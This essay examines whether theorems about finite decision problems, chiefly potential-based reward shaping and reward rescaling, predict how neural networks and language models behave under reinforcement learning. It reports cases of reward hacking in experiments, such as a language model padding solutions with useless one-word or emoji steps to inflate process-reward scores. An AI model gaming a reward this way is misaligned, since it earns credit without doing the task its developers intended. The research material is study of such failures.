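# How well theorems about finite decision problems have predicted the behaviour of large neural networks trained by reinforcement learning

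## What the theorems assume and what would count as a successful prediction

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. DeepMind used it for the Go program AlphaGo, and AI companies now use it in the later stages of training language models. AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what their designers intend, takes much of its theory from reinforcement learning. Several of its best-known results are theorems about which changes to a reward are harmless, whether an observer can infer a reward from behaviour, how far an optimiser can exploit an imperfect reward, and whether optimal behaviour tends to involve gathering power.

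Researchers proved these results for finite Markov decision processes (finite MDPs), decision problems in which one can, in principle, list every situation in a table and compute the best behaviour exactly. Nobody has done this for a large language model, and nobody will. The theorems are still true, but only experiments can show whether they help predict the behaviour of a neural network that stops well short of the optimum and encounters almost none of the situations in the table.

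### A problem small enough to solve by hand

A finite Markov decision process (MDP) consists of finitely many states, finitely many actions, known probabilities for where each action leads, a reward function and a discount rate. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) also includes a distribution over starting states in its formal definition. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there.

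A cart is on a track with two places, Left and Right. It starts at Left, and at each step it can stay or move to the other place. Staying at Left gives a reward of 1, staying at Right gives 3, and moving gives 0. The discount rate, gamma, is 0.9, so each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory. If the cart stays at Left forever, its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If it moves once and then stays at Right, the first step gives no reward and the later steps contribute 0.9 × 3/(1 − 0.9), so its return is 27.

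An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and moving once is optimal here. Staying at Right forever is worth 30 from the moment of arrival. From Left, moving immediately is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, while waiting one step and then moving is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3. If the discount rate, gamma, were below 1/3, the cart would do better to stay at Left.

One more object does a lot of work in the proofs. The occupancy measure of a policy is the vector of discounted frequencies with which it takes each action in each state. For the cart that means four numbers:

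| Policy | Stay at Left | Move from Left | Stay at Right | Move from Right | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at Left for ever | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Move once, then stay | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 27 |
| Move at every step | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at Left, stay at Right | 0.91 | 0.91 | 8.18 | 0 | 25.45 |

Each row's frequencies sum to 10, though some authors rescale them to sum to 1. The return is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that state. In the last row this is 0.91 × 1 + 8.18 × 3, or 25.45 before rounding. Return is therefore linear in the occupancy measure, so an MDP can be solved as a linear program, a method that *Efficient Global Planning in Large MDPs via Stochastic Primal-Dual Optimization* (2022) traces back to work by Manne in 1960.

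The coin-tossing row is also exactly one-eleventh of the first row plus ten-elevenths of the second. The occupancy measures of randomised policies fill the space between those of deterministic ones. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the set of all occupancy measures is a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. Finding an optimal policy then means finding the corner furthest in the direction of the reward.

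### Tables and shared parameters

A tabular learner stores a separate value or action probability for every state, so learning about one state doesn't change what it has stored for another. A learner with function approximation, such as a neural network, computes the values or actions for all states from shared parameters.

The difference appears even on the track if the designer gives the cart a single adjustable number, its probability of moving, and applies it at both places. The cart can then no longer follow the optimal policy, which is to move at one place and stay at the other. Its best policy is to move about 12% of the time, for a return of about 14.8 instead of 27. A network with billions of parameters can represent far better policies, but an update from one state still changes its behaviour in others. Networks generalise because of this coupling, which is also why guarantees for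 tables don't automatically apply to them.

Policy-gradient training is the usual way to train a language model with reinforcement learning. The program samples some behaviour, measures the reward, and makes actions that did better than average more probable and the rest less probable. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that, in the tabular case, the gradient for each action is proportional to the product of how often the policy visits the state, how probable the action already is, and how much better the action is than the policy's average there. Because of the first factor, a tabular learner changes nothing about a state it never visits.

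Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, showed that when the policy is stored as a table, policy-gradient training with exact gradients converges to an optimal policy, provided every state has some chance of being the starting state. The cart always starts at Left, so it doesn't meet even that condition. Training reaches the optimal policy only in the limit, because the parameters have to go to infinity.

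The guarantee needs extra assumptions when parameters are shared. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) notes that there can be exponentially many inferior local maxima in the worst case. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) constructs pairs of one-state problems in which the same algorithm finds the best action in only one of the two. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a practical pitfall the assumption that tabular convergence transfers to neural networks.

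### What happens to a language model

A language model is a policy for choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and engineers use those comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to score outputs. Reinforcement learning then fine-tunes the language model to raise the score. The score is a proxy reward, which training optimises as an imperfect substitute for the true reward, the function that captures what people want.

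Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the reference answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes this as an attempt to prevent the policy from exploiting the reward model, with the limitation that it works only where checking is easy. The signal is less noisy, but correct answers may be rare among the model's samples, so the practical difficulty becomes finding them.

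RLHF usually adds a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the fine-tuned model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. Training then maximises

$$\text{expected reward} - \beta \times \text{KL divergence},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This changes the target. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, derives the policy that maximises the penalised objective: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives a bad answer (reward 0) 90% of the time and a good one (reward 1) 10% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, perfect training raises the good answer to only 23%. With $\beta = 0.1$ it reaches 99.96%. An unpenalised optimal policy would give the good answer every time.

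Because classical RLHF includes a KL penalty, even flawless training would not produce the policy that a theorem about optimal policies describes. But Lambert reports that many RLVR recipes have no KL term, that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and that the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 omit it. In those runs, the policy the theorem describes does maximise the training objective, though training may not reach it.

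### Generated text as a finite MDP

Theorems about finite decision problems formally apply to a chatbot. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write out the correspondence. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. A special end token leads to a final state where nothing more happens, and the whole reward arrives with that token. If response length is capped, as it is in practice, and there are finitely many prompts of bounded length, the decision problem is finite.

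In one respect, a language model fits the definition better than a robot does, because its transition probabilities are known. The chosen token is always added to the end of the text. The model fits less well once it can run code or search the web, because the next state then depends on machines and people outside the text. A smaller mismatch is that Han and Hu don't discount rewards, while many theorems require a discount rate (gamma) below 1. A gamma of 0.999999 reduces the value of a reward 1,000 tokens away by only 0.1%.

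The trouble is size. Vocabularies run from about 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). With 50,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, the number of full-length sequences is

$$50{,}000^{1000} \approx 10^{4699}.$$

A training run that sampled a trillion distinct responses would cover about one part in $10^{4687}$ of the possible responses. A tabular learner would have learned nothing about the rest. A fine-tuned model's behaviour on unseen text comes from its starting parameters and from how updates on the sampled text change its behaviour on other text.

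Any given text can be reached in only one way, by writing it token by token. For a fixed prompt and without discounting, the occupancy of a finished response is therefore the probability that the model produces it, and expected return is the average reward over the model's own responses. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the whole response as one action in a one-step problem, as most RLHF code does, which gives the same expected return.

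Theorems about finite MDPs therefore apply to text generation with a length limit. Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee would hold for a table with more than $10^{4699}$ rows if it were possible to store the table and training started from every row. These theorems usually describe an optimal policy or the limit of unlimited data, and a real network has neither. They might still tell us something about the network, because return gives no weight to text that a model never writes. A policy could perform very badly on nearly every sequence in the table and still earn close to the best possible return.

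### Four kinds of claim

How well a theorem travels depends partly on what sort of claim it makes.

An invariance theorem identifies a change to the reward function that leaves something else, such as the optimal policy, unchanged. For example, if every reward on the cart's track is doubled, moving once remains optimal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues catalogue the changes that preserve optimal policies and those that preserve the data from which someone might infer a reward. The second group determines identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one reward function or only a set of them. The results for optimal policies don't cover how a neural network learns those policies, and two rewards with identical optimal policies can require very different amounts of training.

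*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. It proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant (setting aside pairs that rank every policy identically). The proof relies on the linearity visible in the cart's table. An impossibility theorem of this kind guarantees that the polytope contains two policies where the second has a higher proxy return and a lower true return than the first, but not that training will ever move from the first to the second.

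Other theorems make claims about most reward functions, and the theorem on power-seeking is the best-known example. "Most" depends on a way of counting reward functions, and designers don't choose rewards at random. Even if the count is right, applying the theorem still requires an argument that the rewards people use, and the policies that training finds, resemble the majority.

Claims about the path of training come closest to what an engineer monitors during a training run. They include the tabular convergence guarantee and results about over-optimisation, the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. These claims need the most detailed assumptions about the learning method, so they may no longer hold if the method changes, even when the reward and the environment stay the same.

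### Verdicts, and what a fair test needs

Even if a theorem is correct, it can be wrong to extrapolate from it and expect a network to behave as the optimal policy or the tabular learner would. Comparing that expectation with an experiment has four possible outcomes.

A prediction *held for the stated reason* if the effect appeared and the mechanism in the proof produced it. It was *observed but for another reason* if the effect appeared but something outside the proof explains it better. It *failed* if the assumptions were close enough to true and the effect did not appear. The theorem *made no prediction* if it was compatible with any result the experiment could have found. For example, if a thousand reward functions would still fit unlimited data, the theorem is consistent with a network settling on any of them, and whichever one the network settles on can look like a confirmation afterwards.

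An experiment is a fair test of a theorem only if it meets, or nearly meets, the theorem's assumptions. A model trained briefly under a heavy KL penalty is not a near-optimal policy for the reward, so its behaviour is not evidence for or against a theorem about optimal policies. How close the experiment must come is a judgement call, though it helps if the researchers measured the gap, for instance by comparing the network's return with the exact optimum in a problem small enough to solve.

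The test also needs a quantity that could have come out differently. For example, an experiment can contradict the prediction that two given rewards will lead to equal true return after training, but not the general claim that imperfect rewards are dangerous.

The last requirement is a rival explanation and a way to distinguish it from the theorem's. If two networks trained on different rewards with a shared optimal policy end up behaving alike, the invariance theorem would explain the result. But they might also behave alike because neither learned much from its reward and both still behave roughly as they did at the start. Training a third network on a reward with a different optimal policy would separate the two explanations. If it ends up behaving like the first two, their agreement is not evidence for the theorem.

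## Potential-based shaping: extra rewards that should not change the best policy

Many tasks give a reward only at the end, and a learner that starts out acting at random may never reach it. Engineers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. The learner can then collect the progress rewards without finishing the task. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

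Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of states. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward gives 2 and a move back gives −1, for a total of 1. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more reward than it would from any trip to the goal.

### The theorem and its proof

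Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer picks any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Each transition from a state $s$ to a state $s'$ then earns an extra

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The theorem is that adding this bonus does not change which policies are optimal, however badly the designer chooses Φ.

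The proof adds up the bonuses along a trajectory. Each potential enters the sum twice, once with a plus sign when the learner arrives in a state and once with a minus sign when it takes its next step, and the discounting makes the two amounts equal. After $T$ steps only the first and last potentials remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

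With finitely many states, $\Phi$ is bounded, so if $\gamma$ is below 1 the last term shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$. A policy does not affect the starting state, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount. Klassen notes that shaping therefore preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones. This matters for neural networks because they rarely reach the optimum.

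The cart on its two-place track shows the cancellation. Let Φ(Left) = 0, Φ(Right) = 10 and gamma = 0.9. Moving to Right earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and moving back costs 10. The cost comes one step later, so the loop as a whole earns 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Staying at Right also costs 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 per step, which gradually pays back the 9 that the cart received on arrival. A plain bonus of 9 for each move to Right, with no charge afterwards, gives very different totals:

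| Policy | Original return | With the potential | With the plain bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at Left for ever | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Move once, then stay | 27 | 27 | 36 |
| Move at every step | 0 | 0 | 47.4 |

The plain bonus makes shuttling the best policy, even though it earns nothing in the original task.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any bonus without the potential-based form changes the optimal policy for some choice of transition probabilities and reward function. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, calls this a partial converse because it assumes complete transition dynamics, and cites a 2022 result by Jenner and colleagues that assumes less.

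So a designer who doesn't know the task needs the potential-based form to guarantee that the best policy won't change. In a particular task, other bonuses can be harmless. For example, paying the cart 1 extra for staying at Right is not potential-based, yet moving once is still optimal. But if staying at Right originally paid 0.5 instead of 3, the cart should stay at Left for a return of 10, and the same bonus would make moving look better, at 13.5. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues characterise all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies. Because different rewards can have the same optimal policies, rewards are ambiguous when an observer tries to infer them from behaviour.

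### Episodes that end

Each potential is cancelled at the next step, so if an episode ends after $T$ steps, the last potential remains and the learner gains by finishing where the potential is high. Suppose the cart gets only one step. Staying at Left gives a reward of 1 and moving gives 0, so it should stay. With the potential above, moving gives 9. Setting the potential to zero when the episode ends, whichever state the cart is in, brings the reward for moving back to 0. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this also applies to training episodes cut off by a time limit.

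The condition is easy to miss. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model's progress scores as the potential for a separate agent, and prove that wrong scores can't change the optimal policies of a task that never ends. They test this on a task with three states in a row. Moving forward twice earns 1, while the other action earns −0.1 and returns the agent to the start. The optimal policy stays the same under all four potentials they try, including one with values 10 to 20 times the size of the reward. But when every state has potential 1, they report a best shaped return of 0.71, which is the original 0.9, minus the starting state's potential of 1, plus 0.81 left over from the discounted potential of the end state. If the end state had a potential of −10 and the others 0, the same calculation would give a return of 0.9 − 8.1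 = −7.2 for finishing and −1 for going back to the start forever, so the agent would do better never to finish.

Adding a constant to every reward can also change the best policy if the task ends. In a task that never ends, adding $c$ to each reward is the same as using the constant potential $c/(\gamma-1)$, so the best policy stays the same. In a task that ends, the number of times the learner collects the constant depends on its policy. If each step gives a reward of −1 until the learner reaches a goal, adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, and the learner has a reason to stay away from the goal. Müller and Kudenko point out that a 2022 analysis of constant reward shifts by Sun and colleagues left this case out.

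### What the bonus does to learning

Designers add shaping rewards to speed up learning, but the theorem does not cover learning speed. Two later results show how shaping could increase it.

The first concerns Q-learning, which keeps a table of Q-values, estimates of the return from taking each action in each state. After each step, it moves the Q-value for the state and action just used towards the reward plus the discounted best Q-value in the next state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two such learners. One receives the shaping rewards. The other receives only the original rewards, but has Φ(s) added to its initial Q-values for every action in each state s. If both go through the same experiences, their Q-values change by the same amounts at every step. The second learner's update includes an extra γΦ(s′) from the next state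 and subtracts an extra Φ(s) for the current one, which together equal the first learner's shaping reward. Since Φ(s) is the same for all actions in a state, the two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities under all the usual rules.

For a learner that stores its values in a table, potential-based shaping amounts to starting from different values, which training eventually overwrites. Good starting values can greatly speed up learning. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, because then, in a deterministic task, the best action earns an immediate reward of zero and every worse action earns less. But Wiewiora notes that a learner whose starting values are too low may need time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal even once.

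It is hard to encode a chosen potential Φ(s) in a neural network's starting weights, but the programmer can add it to the network's output as a fixed term. Training this network on the original rewards then has the same effect as training a fresh network on shaped rewards, because the errors and gradients match.

For policy-gradient training, the other result is from *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023), which proved that potential-based shaping leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged but can raise its variance. The update for an action depends on the return that follows it, and by the telescoping sum, shaping subtracts Φ(s) from that return, where s is the state in which the action was taken. Φ(s) is the same whichever action the policy samples, so subtracting it does not change the average update.

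The starting potential doesn't cancel in each sample, though. In a one-step problem with two equally likely actions that give rewards of 1 and 0, the sampled gradient for the better action's parameter is 0.5 or 0, with an average of 0.25. A starting potential of 0.5 makes both samples exactly 0.25, which removes all the noise. A starting potential of −10 makes them 5.5 and −5. The average is still 0.25, but a learner would need far more samples to estimate it accurately.

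Gupta and colleagues' result covers updates that use the full sampled return. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular policy-gradient method for robots and language models, usually mixes sampled rewards with predictions from a second network that estimates values. In that case, adding a potential also in effect changes the second network's initial estimates, so it can change the expected updates while that network is still inaccurate.

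### A running robot

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) ran one of the more careful early tests with a neural network. They used PPO to train a simulated MIT Humanoid to run, with 4,096 copies in parallel and 1,000 rounds of updates. The policy network controlled ten leg joints.

They compared three sets of rewards. The baseline mainly rewarded the robot for matching a commanded speed and turning rate. The second set added direct bonuses for an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres and well-aligned legs. The third used the same three quantities as potentials. They trained ten policies with each set and compared the policies on the baseline rewards alone.

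Potential-based shaping, direct bonuses and the baseline all reached similar performance. Shaping gave a slightly higher return and reached it slightly sooner, though Jeon and colleagues call the gain in speed marginal. It had a larger effect on the variance between the ten runs, which was 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct bonuses and 2.025 for the baseline.

The results of changing the weights are more relevant to the theorem. They varied each bonus from a tenth of its tuned weight to ten times it. Large direct bonuses made the robot run worse, especially the one for an upright torso, since a runner's torso naturally leans and sways. The potential-based versions were far less sensitive to the weights. Even at the tuned weights, the direct bonuses held the robot's average height at 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, while the potential-based policies ran at 0.639 metres.

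Jeon and colleagues departed from the theorem in one way. They set gamma to 1 inside the bonus, because discounting there made training unstable, but kept it at 0.99 for the return. The bonuses then no longer cancel completely when summed, and $(1-0.99)$, or 1%, of the direct bonus remains at each step. This remainder is small, which is consistent with the low sensitivity to weights. A direct bonus at a hundredth of the weight would have been a useful control, because it has nearly the same optimal policies as the shaped reward but lacks the immediate signal.

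The prediction that heavy shaping won't pull a network away from its original task *held for the stated reason*, to within that 1%. Networks trained with and without shaping can still behave differently. The baseline policies ran with their legs turned inward and often fell during fast turns, and the potentials corrected the gait. The rewards had nearly the same optimal policies, but training without shaping settled on a worse policy.

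### A constant that should not matter

Müller and Kudenko tested the link between potentials and starting values directly. They added $b/(\gamma-1)$ to the potential of every state except those where an episode ends. This raises the reward by $b$ on each step that doesn't end the episode, without changing which states the potential favours or which policy is optimal.

Müller and Kudenko began with a tabular learner on a 25-by-25 grid, using the optimal values as the potential, the best guidance a potential can give. When all the Q-values started at 0, the learner converged quickly. When they started at 1 or −1, it did not converge within 100,000 steps. In further grid experiments with a reward only at the goal, they set the starting values to −1, 0 or 1 and tried shifting the potential by several constants. In each case, only the constant that matched the starting value led to the optimal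 policy within 250,000 steps. Wiewiora's equivalence explains why, since learning depends on the sum of the starting value and the potential, and the right constant corrects that sum.

They then trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns Q-values, on two standard control problems, with ten training runs per setting. In Cart Pole, the learner receives a reward of 1 for every step it keeps a pole balanced. The potential favoured a small pole angle. The network learned faster and reached a better policy than without shaping when $b$ was at or below zero, but its performance stayed close to zero when $b$ was above zero.

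A constant can do a lot of harm to learning without changing the best policy. With gamma at 0.99 and $b = 1$, each step with the pole up earns an extra 1, and the final step, when the pole falls, earns an extra 100. The discounted total of these extras is 100 whether the pole falls after one step or after five hundred. But an untrained network outputs Q-values of roughly −1 to 1. It learns immediately that dropping the pole earns an extra 100, but needs a lot of training to learn that the extras from balancing have the same discounted total.

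In Mountain Car, every step gives a reward of $-1$ until a car reaches the top of a hill, and the potential was higher at higher speeds. Networks solved the task reliably only with $b = 0$ and $b = 1$, and did best with $b = 1$, which offsets the $-1$ reward for each step. The constants could not be matched precisely to a network's starting values, because training on some states also changes the network's values for states not yet visited. The effect was still in the direction that the tabular theory predicts.

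Attempts to learn the potential during training have had mixed results. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced a method that turns any advice into a changing potential over states and actions. They claimed that it preserved the optimal policy, and it did speed up learning. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found a mistake in the proof and showed that bad advice could leave the learner with a suboptimal policy. When they corrected the method, good advice no longer made learning faster.

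Bonuses with no guarantee can be very effective. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write bonuses for small grid tasks and revise them after short training runs. In one task, which requires the agent to fetch a key and open a door, success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6%. On another, which requires crossing a lava field through a gap, success fell from 64.4% to 38.2% with the model's first, unrevised bonuses, though results varied widely between runs. One common failure was what they call reward flooding, in which the agent accumulates bonuses without finishing the task.

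The shaping theorem *made no prediction* about learning speed. It holds whether a perfect potential helps at once or training with it fails to converge in time. Wiewiora's equivalence predicted that starting values and constants would affect learning speed, and in Müller and Kudenko's networks this *held for the stated reason*.

### Step scores in language-model reasoning

A language model solving a mathematical problem may write dozens of steps before anything checks the answer. Some engineers therefore use a process reward model, a network that scores each step as it appears. Adding those scores to the reward creates the same problem as in the bicycle experiment, because a model can collect more scores by writing more steps.

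Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed exactly this. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with PPO on mathematical problems and then tested it on the MATH benchmark:

| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90% |
| Correct final answer | 30.58% |
| Correct answer plus raw step scores | 11.16% |
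| Correct answer plus differenced scores | 30.68% |
| Correct answer plus capped and differenced scores | 31.44% |

The figure for raw scores comes from the first of five passes through the data, because performance fell further in later passes. The model had learned to pad its solutions with short, useless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. One response received a return of 146.42, although each step can score at most 1.

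With differencing, padding no longer increased the reward. Accuracy was only 0.10 percentage points higher than when rewarding the correct answer alone, or 0.86 points higher with capping as well. Differencing therefore removed the harm that the step scores had done, but there is only weak evidence that the differenced scores helped.

The formula also differs from the theorem's. Gao and colleagues reward each step with its own score minus the score of the next step, and drop the last score. From any step onward, the bonuses add up to that step's own score, however much text follows. Under the theorem, they would add up to minus the potential of the text before the step, which the step can't affect. Gao and colleagues' version can therefore still favour steps that score well over steps that lead to the right answer. As in potential-based shaping, though, the total doesn't grow with the number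 of steps.

Bounding the total reward can be enough to prevent training from collapsing, even without taking differences of potentials. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) valued a solution by its lowest step score instead of the sum of its step scores. With the sum, training collapsed early as the model learned to write preparatory thinking without ever solving the problem. With the minimum, training on step scores matched the performance of training on verified answers in about 30% as many training steps. The method isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, and they still found some reward hacking, including one-step responses.

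Work from 2026 refers to the theorem more often, but does not always meet its conditions. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states two of these conditions for language-model agents, that the bonus must use the same discount as the return and that the potential must be zero at the end. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes predicted response length as a potential, and notes that the standard guarantee applies directly only if the potential stays fixed while the policy trains.

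Methods most visibly break the end condition. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) presents its bonus as leaving the optimal policy unchanged, but the differences in potential add up to the score of the finished response. The bonus therefore simply rewards a high score and can rank one correct answer above another.

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) keeps the final potential so that failed attempts get partial credit. This can change which policy is best. If full success earns 1, a model that always gets halfway earns 0.5, while a model that solves 40% of problems and makes no progress on the rest earns only 0.4.

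*SHAPE* (2026) discourages long-winded reasoning with a discount that depends on the length of each segment, and reports higher accuracy with fewer tokens. An exact potential could not make a short correct solution worth more than a long one, so a deliberate preference for brevity has to come from something the theorem does not cover.

When a language model's rewards are undiscounted and the final potential is zero, the bonuses for a complete response add up to minus the potential of the prompt. This total is the same for every response to that prompt, so neither padding nor any other change to the response can increase it. A training method that treats the whole response as one action would therefore learn nothing from the bonuses. They can help only if the method assigns credit to individual steps or tokens.

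For language models, the expected protection against padding was *observed but for another reason*. Gao and colleagues' differences worked because they capped the reward a model could collect, and Cheng and colleagues got a similar benefit by using a minimum, which doesn't involve a potential. Neither experiment tested whether exact potential-based shaping leaves a trained language model pursuing its original objective. Such a test would need the right discount and a potential that is zero at the end, with a deliberately bad process reward model supplying the potential's other values. If the theorem carries over, the language model might learn slowly, but it would have no incentive to pad.

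## Rescaled, equally ranked and random rewards

The theory of finite MDPs also covers simpler changes to the reward than potential-based shaping. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because every return is multiplied by that number too. Two reward functions that rank all policies in the same order have the same optimal policies. If a coin toss decides the reward regardless of what the agent does, every policy has the same expected return, so the expected policy gradient is zero.

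### Changing the scale

In plain policy-gradient training, doubling the rewards doubles each update, and halving the learning rate undoes this. The change is harder to correct in networks that estimate values, because their starting weights and internal signals don't double along with the rewards. If the Q-values are instead stored in a table that starts at zero, its entries double and the agent makes the same choices.

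In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested how multiplying rewards by a constant affects DDPG, an algorithm that trains one network to estimate returns and another to choose actions that the first rates highly. Engineers who used DDPG often multiplied rewards by 0.1. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the agent failed to learn when the multiplier was below 0.01. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, changed the multiplier's effect, which suggests that the sensitivity came from the networks rather than the task. However, the results were inconsistent across environments, and Henderson and colleagues ran only five trials per setting.

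The theorem still holds, because the best way to run is the same at every reward scale. It doesn't cover whether DDPG will find that way of running.

When a language model is trained with a KL penalty, the scale of the rewards matters, because multiplying them by 10 has the same effect as dividing the penalty's coefficient, β, by 10. The invariance theorem doesn't apply here, because it is about maximising reward alone.

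Many RLVR recipes drop the penalty and use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the scale by arithmetic. For each prompt, the model writes a group of G responses. GRPO then replaces each reward $r_i$ with an advantage, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, write as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

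If four responses get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, their advantages are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Rewards of 100, 0, 0 and 0 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. Subtracting the mean also cancels constant shifts. Scale invariance is therefore *observed but for another reason*, since it would hold at every step even in a run that never came near an optimal policy.

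GRPO also removes some differences in scale that ought to matter. It divides by the standard deviation of rewards separately for each prompt, so multiplying the rewards for safety questions by ten, relative to those for joke requests, has no effect. It also introduces its own weights, which depend on how many responses in the group are correct. In a group of 16, a single correct response gets an advantage of 3.87, but if half the group is correct, each correct response gets only 1. Variants that subtract the mean without dividing keep the designer's weights but are again sensitive to the overall scale.

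### A perfect ranking that teaches slowly

Engineers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that reinforcement learning with a perfectly accurate reward model can still be very slow.

Ranking all responses correctly is a weaker condition than ranking all policies correctly. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and a reward model gives them 1, 0.1 and 0, which preserves their order. Always giving the second response has a true expected reward of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for tossing a coin between the first and third. Under the reward model, the coin toss still gets 0.5 but the second response gets only 0.1, so the two policies are ranked the wrong way round. Always giving the first response is best under both rewards, so without a KL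 penalty they share an optimal policy.

How quickly training approaches that policy depends on the scores of the responses that the model writes now. Here is an example with two reward models, whose scores must lie between −1 and 1:

| Response | Current probability | True reward | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 90% | 0 | 0.99 | −1 |
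| Gibberish | One in a billion | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The inaccurate model mistakenly ranks gibberish above a wrong answer. With the accurate model, the average score is 0.991, so the tabular gradient for the correct answer (its probability times the difference between its score and the average) is 0.1 × 0.009 = 0.0009. With the inaccurate model, the average is −0.8 and the gradient is 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18, 200 times as large. The accurate model's gradient is small because the model uses almost its whole range of scores to separate gibberish from everything else, and the language model hardly ever writes gibberish.

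Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores over the current policy's responses. It is 0.000009 for the accurate model and 0.36 for the inaccurate one. They prove that low variance makes both the gradient and the higher derivatives small, so the gradient can't grow quickly during training. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum ten times as long.

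That bound covers neural networks that write text token by token. A stronger result holds for tabular policies trained with exact gradients. For any starting policy, training with some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily longer to raise the true reward than training with some almost completely inaccurate one. Which reward model works best also depends on the language model being trained. For example, the accurate model in the table would immediately give a strong signal to a language model that wrote gibberish half the time.

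Razin and colleagues tested the theory on language models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that reward variance mattered alongside accuracy. Training on a proxy could work better than training on the true reward if the proxy had higher variance. They report that their conclusions also apply to GRPO, although GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which would remove the handicap in the table by making a gap of 0.01 as large as a gap of 2. Division can't help when every response in a group gets the same score, and it magnifies gaps that are only noise.

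The equal-ranking theorem made no prediction about how fast training would go. The prediction from reward variance was about the path of training, and in these experiments it was correct for the reason stated.

### Random rewards that raised test scores

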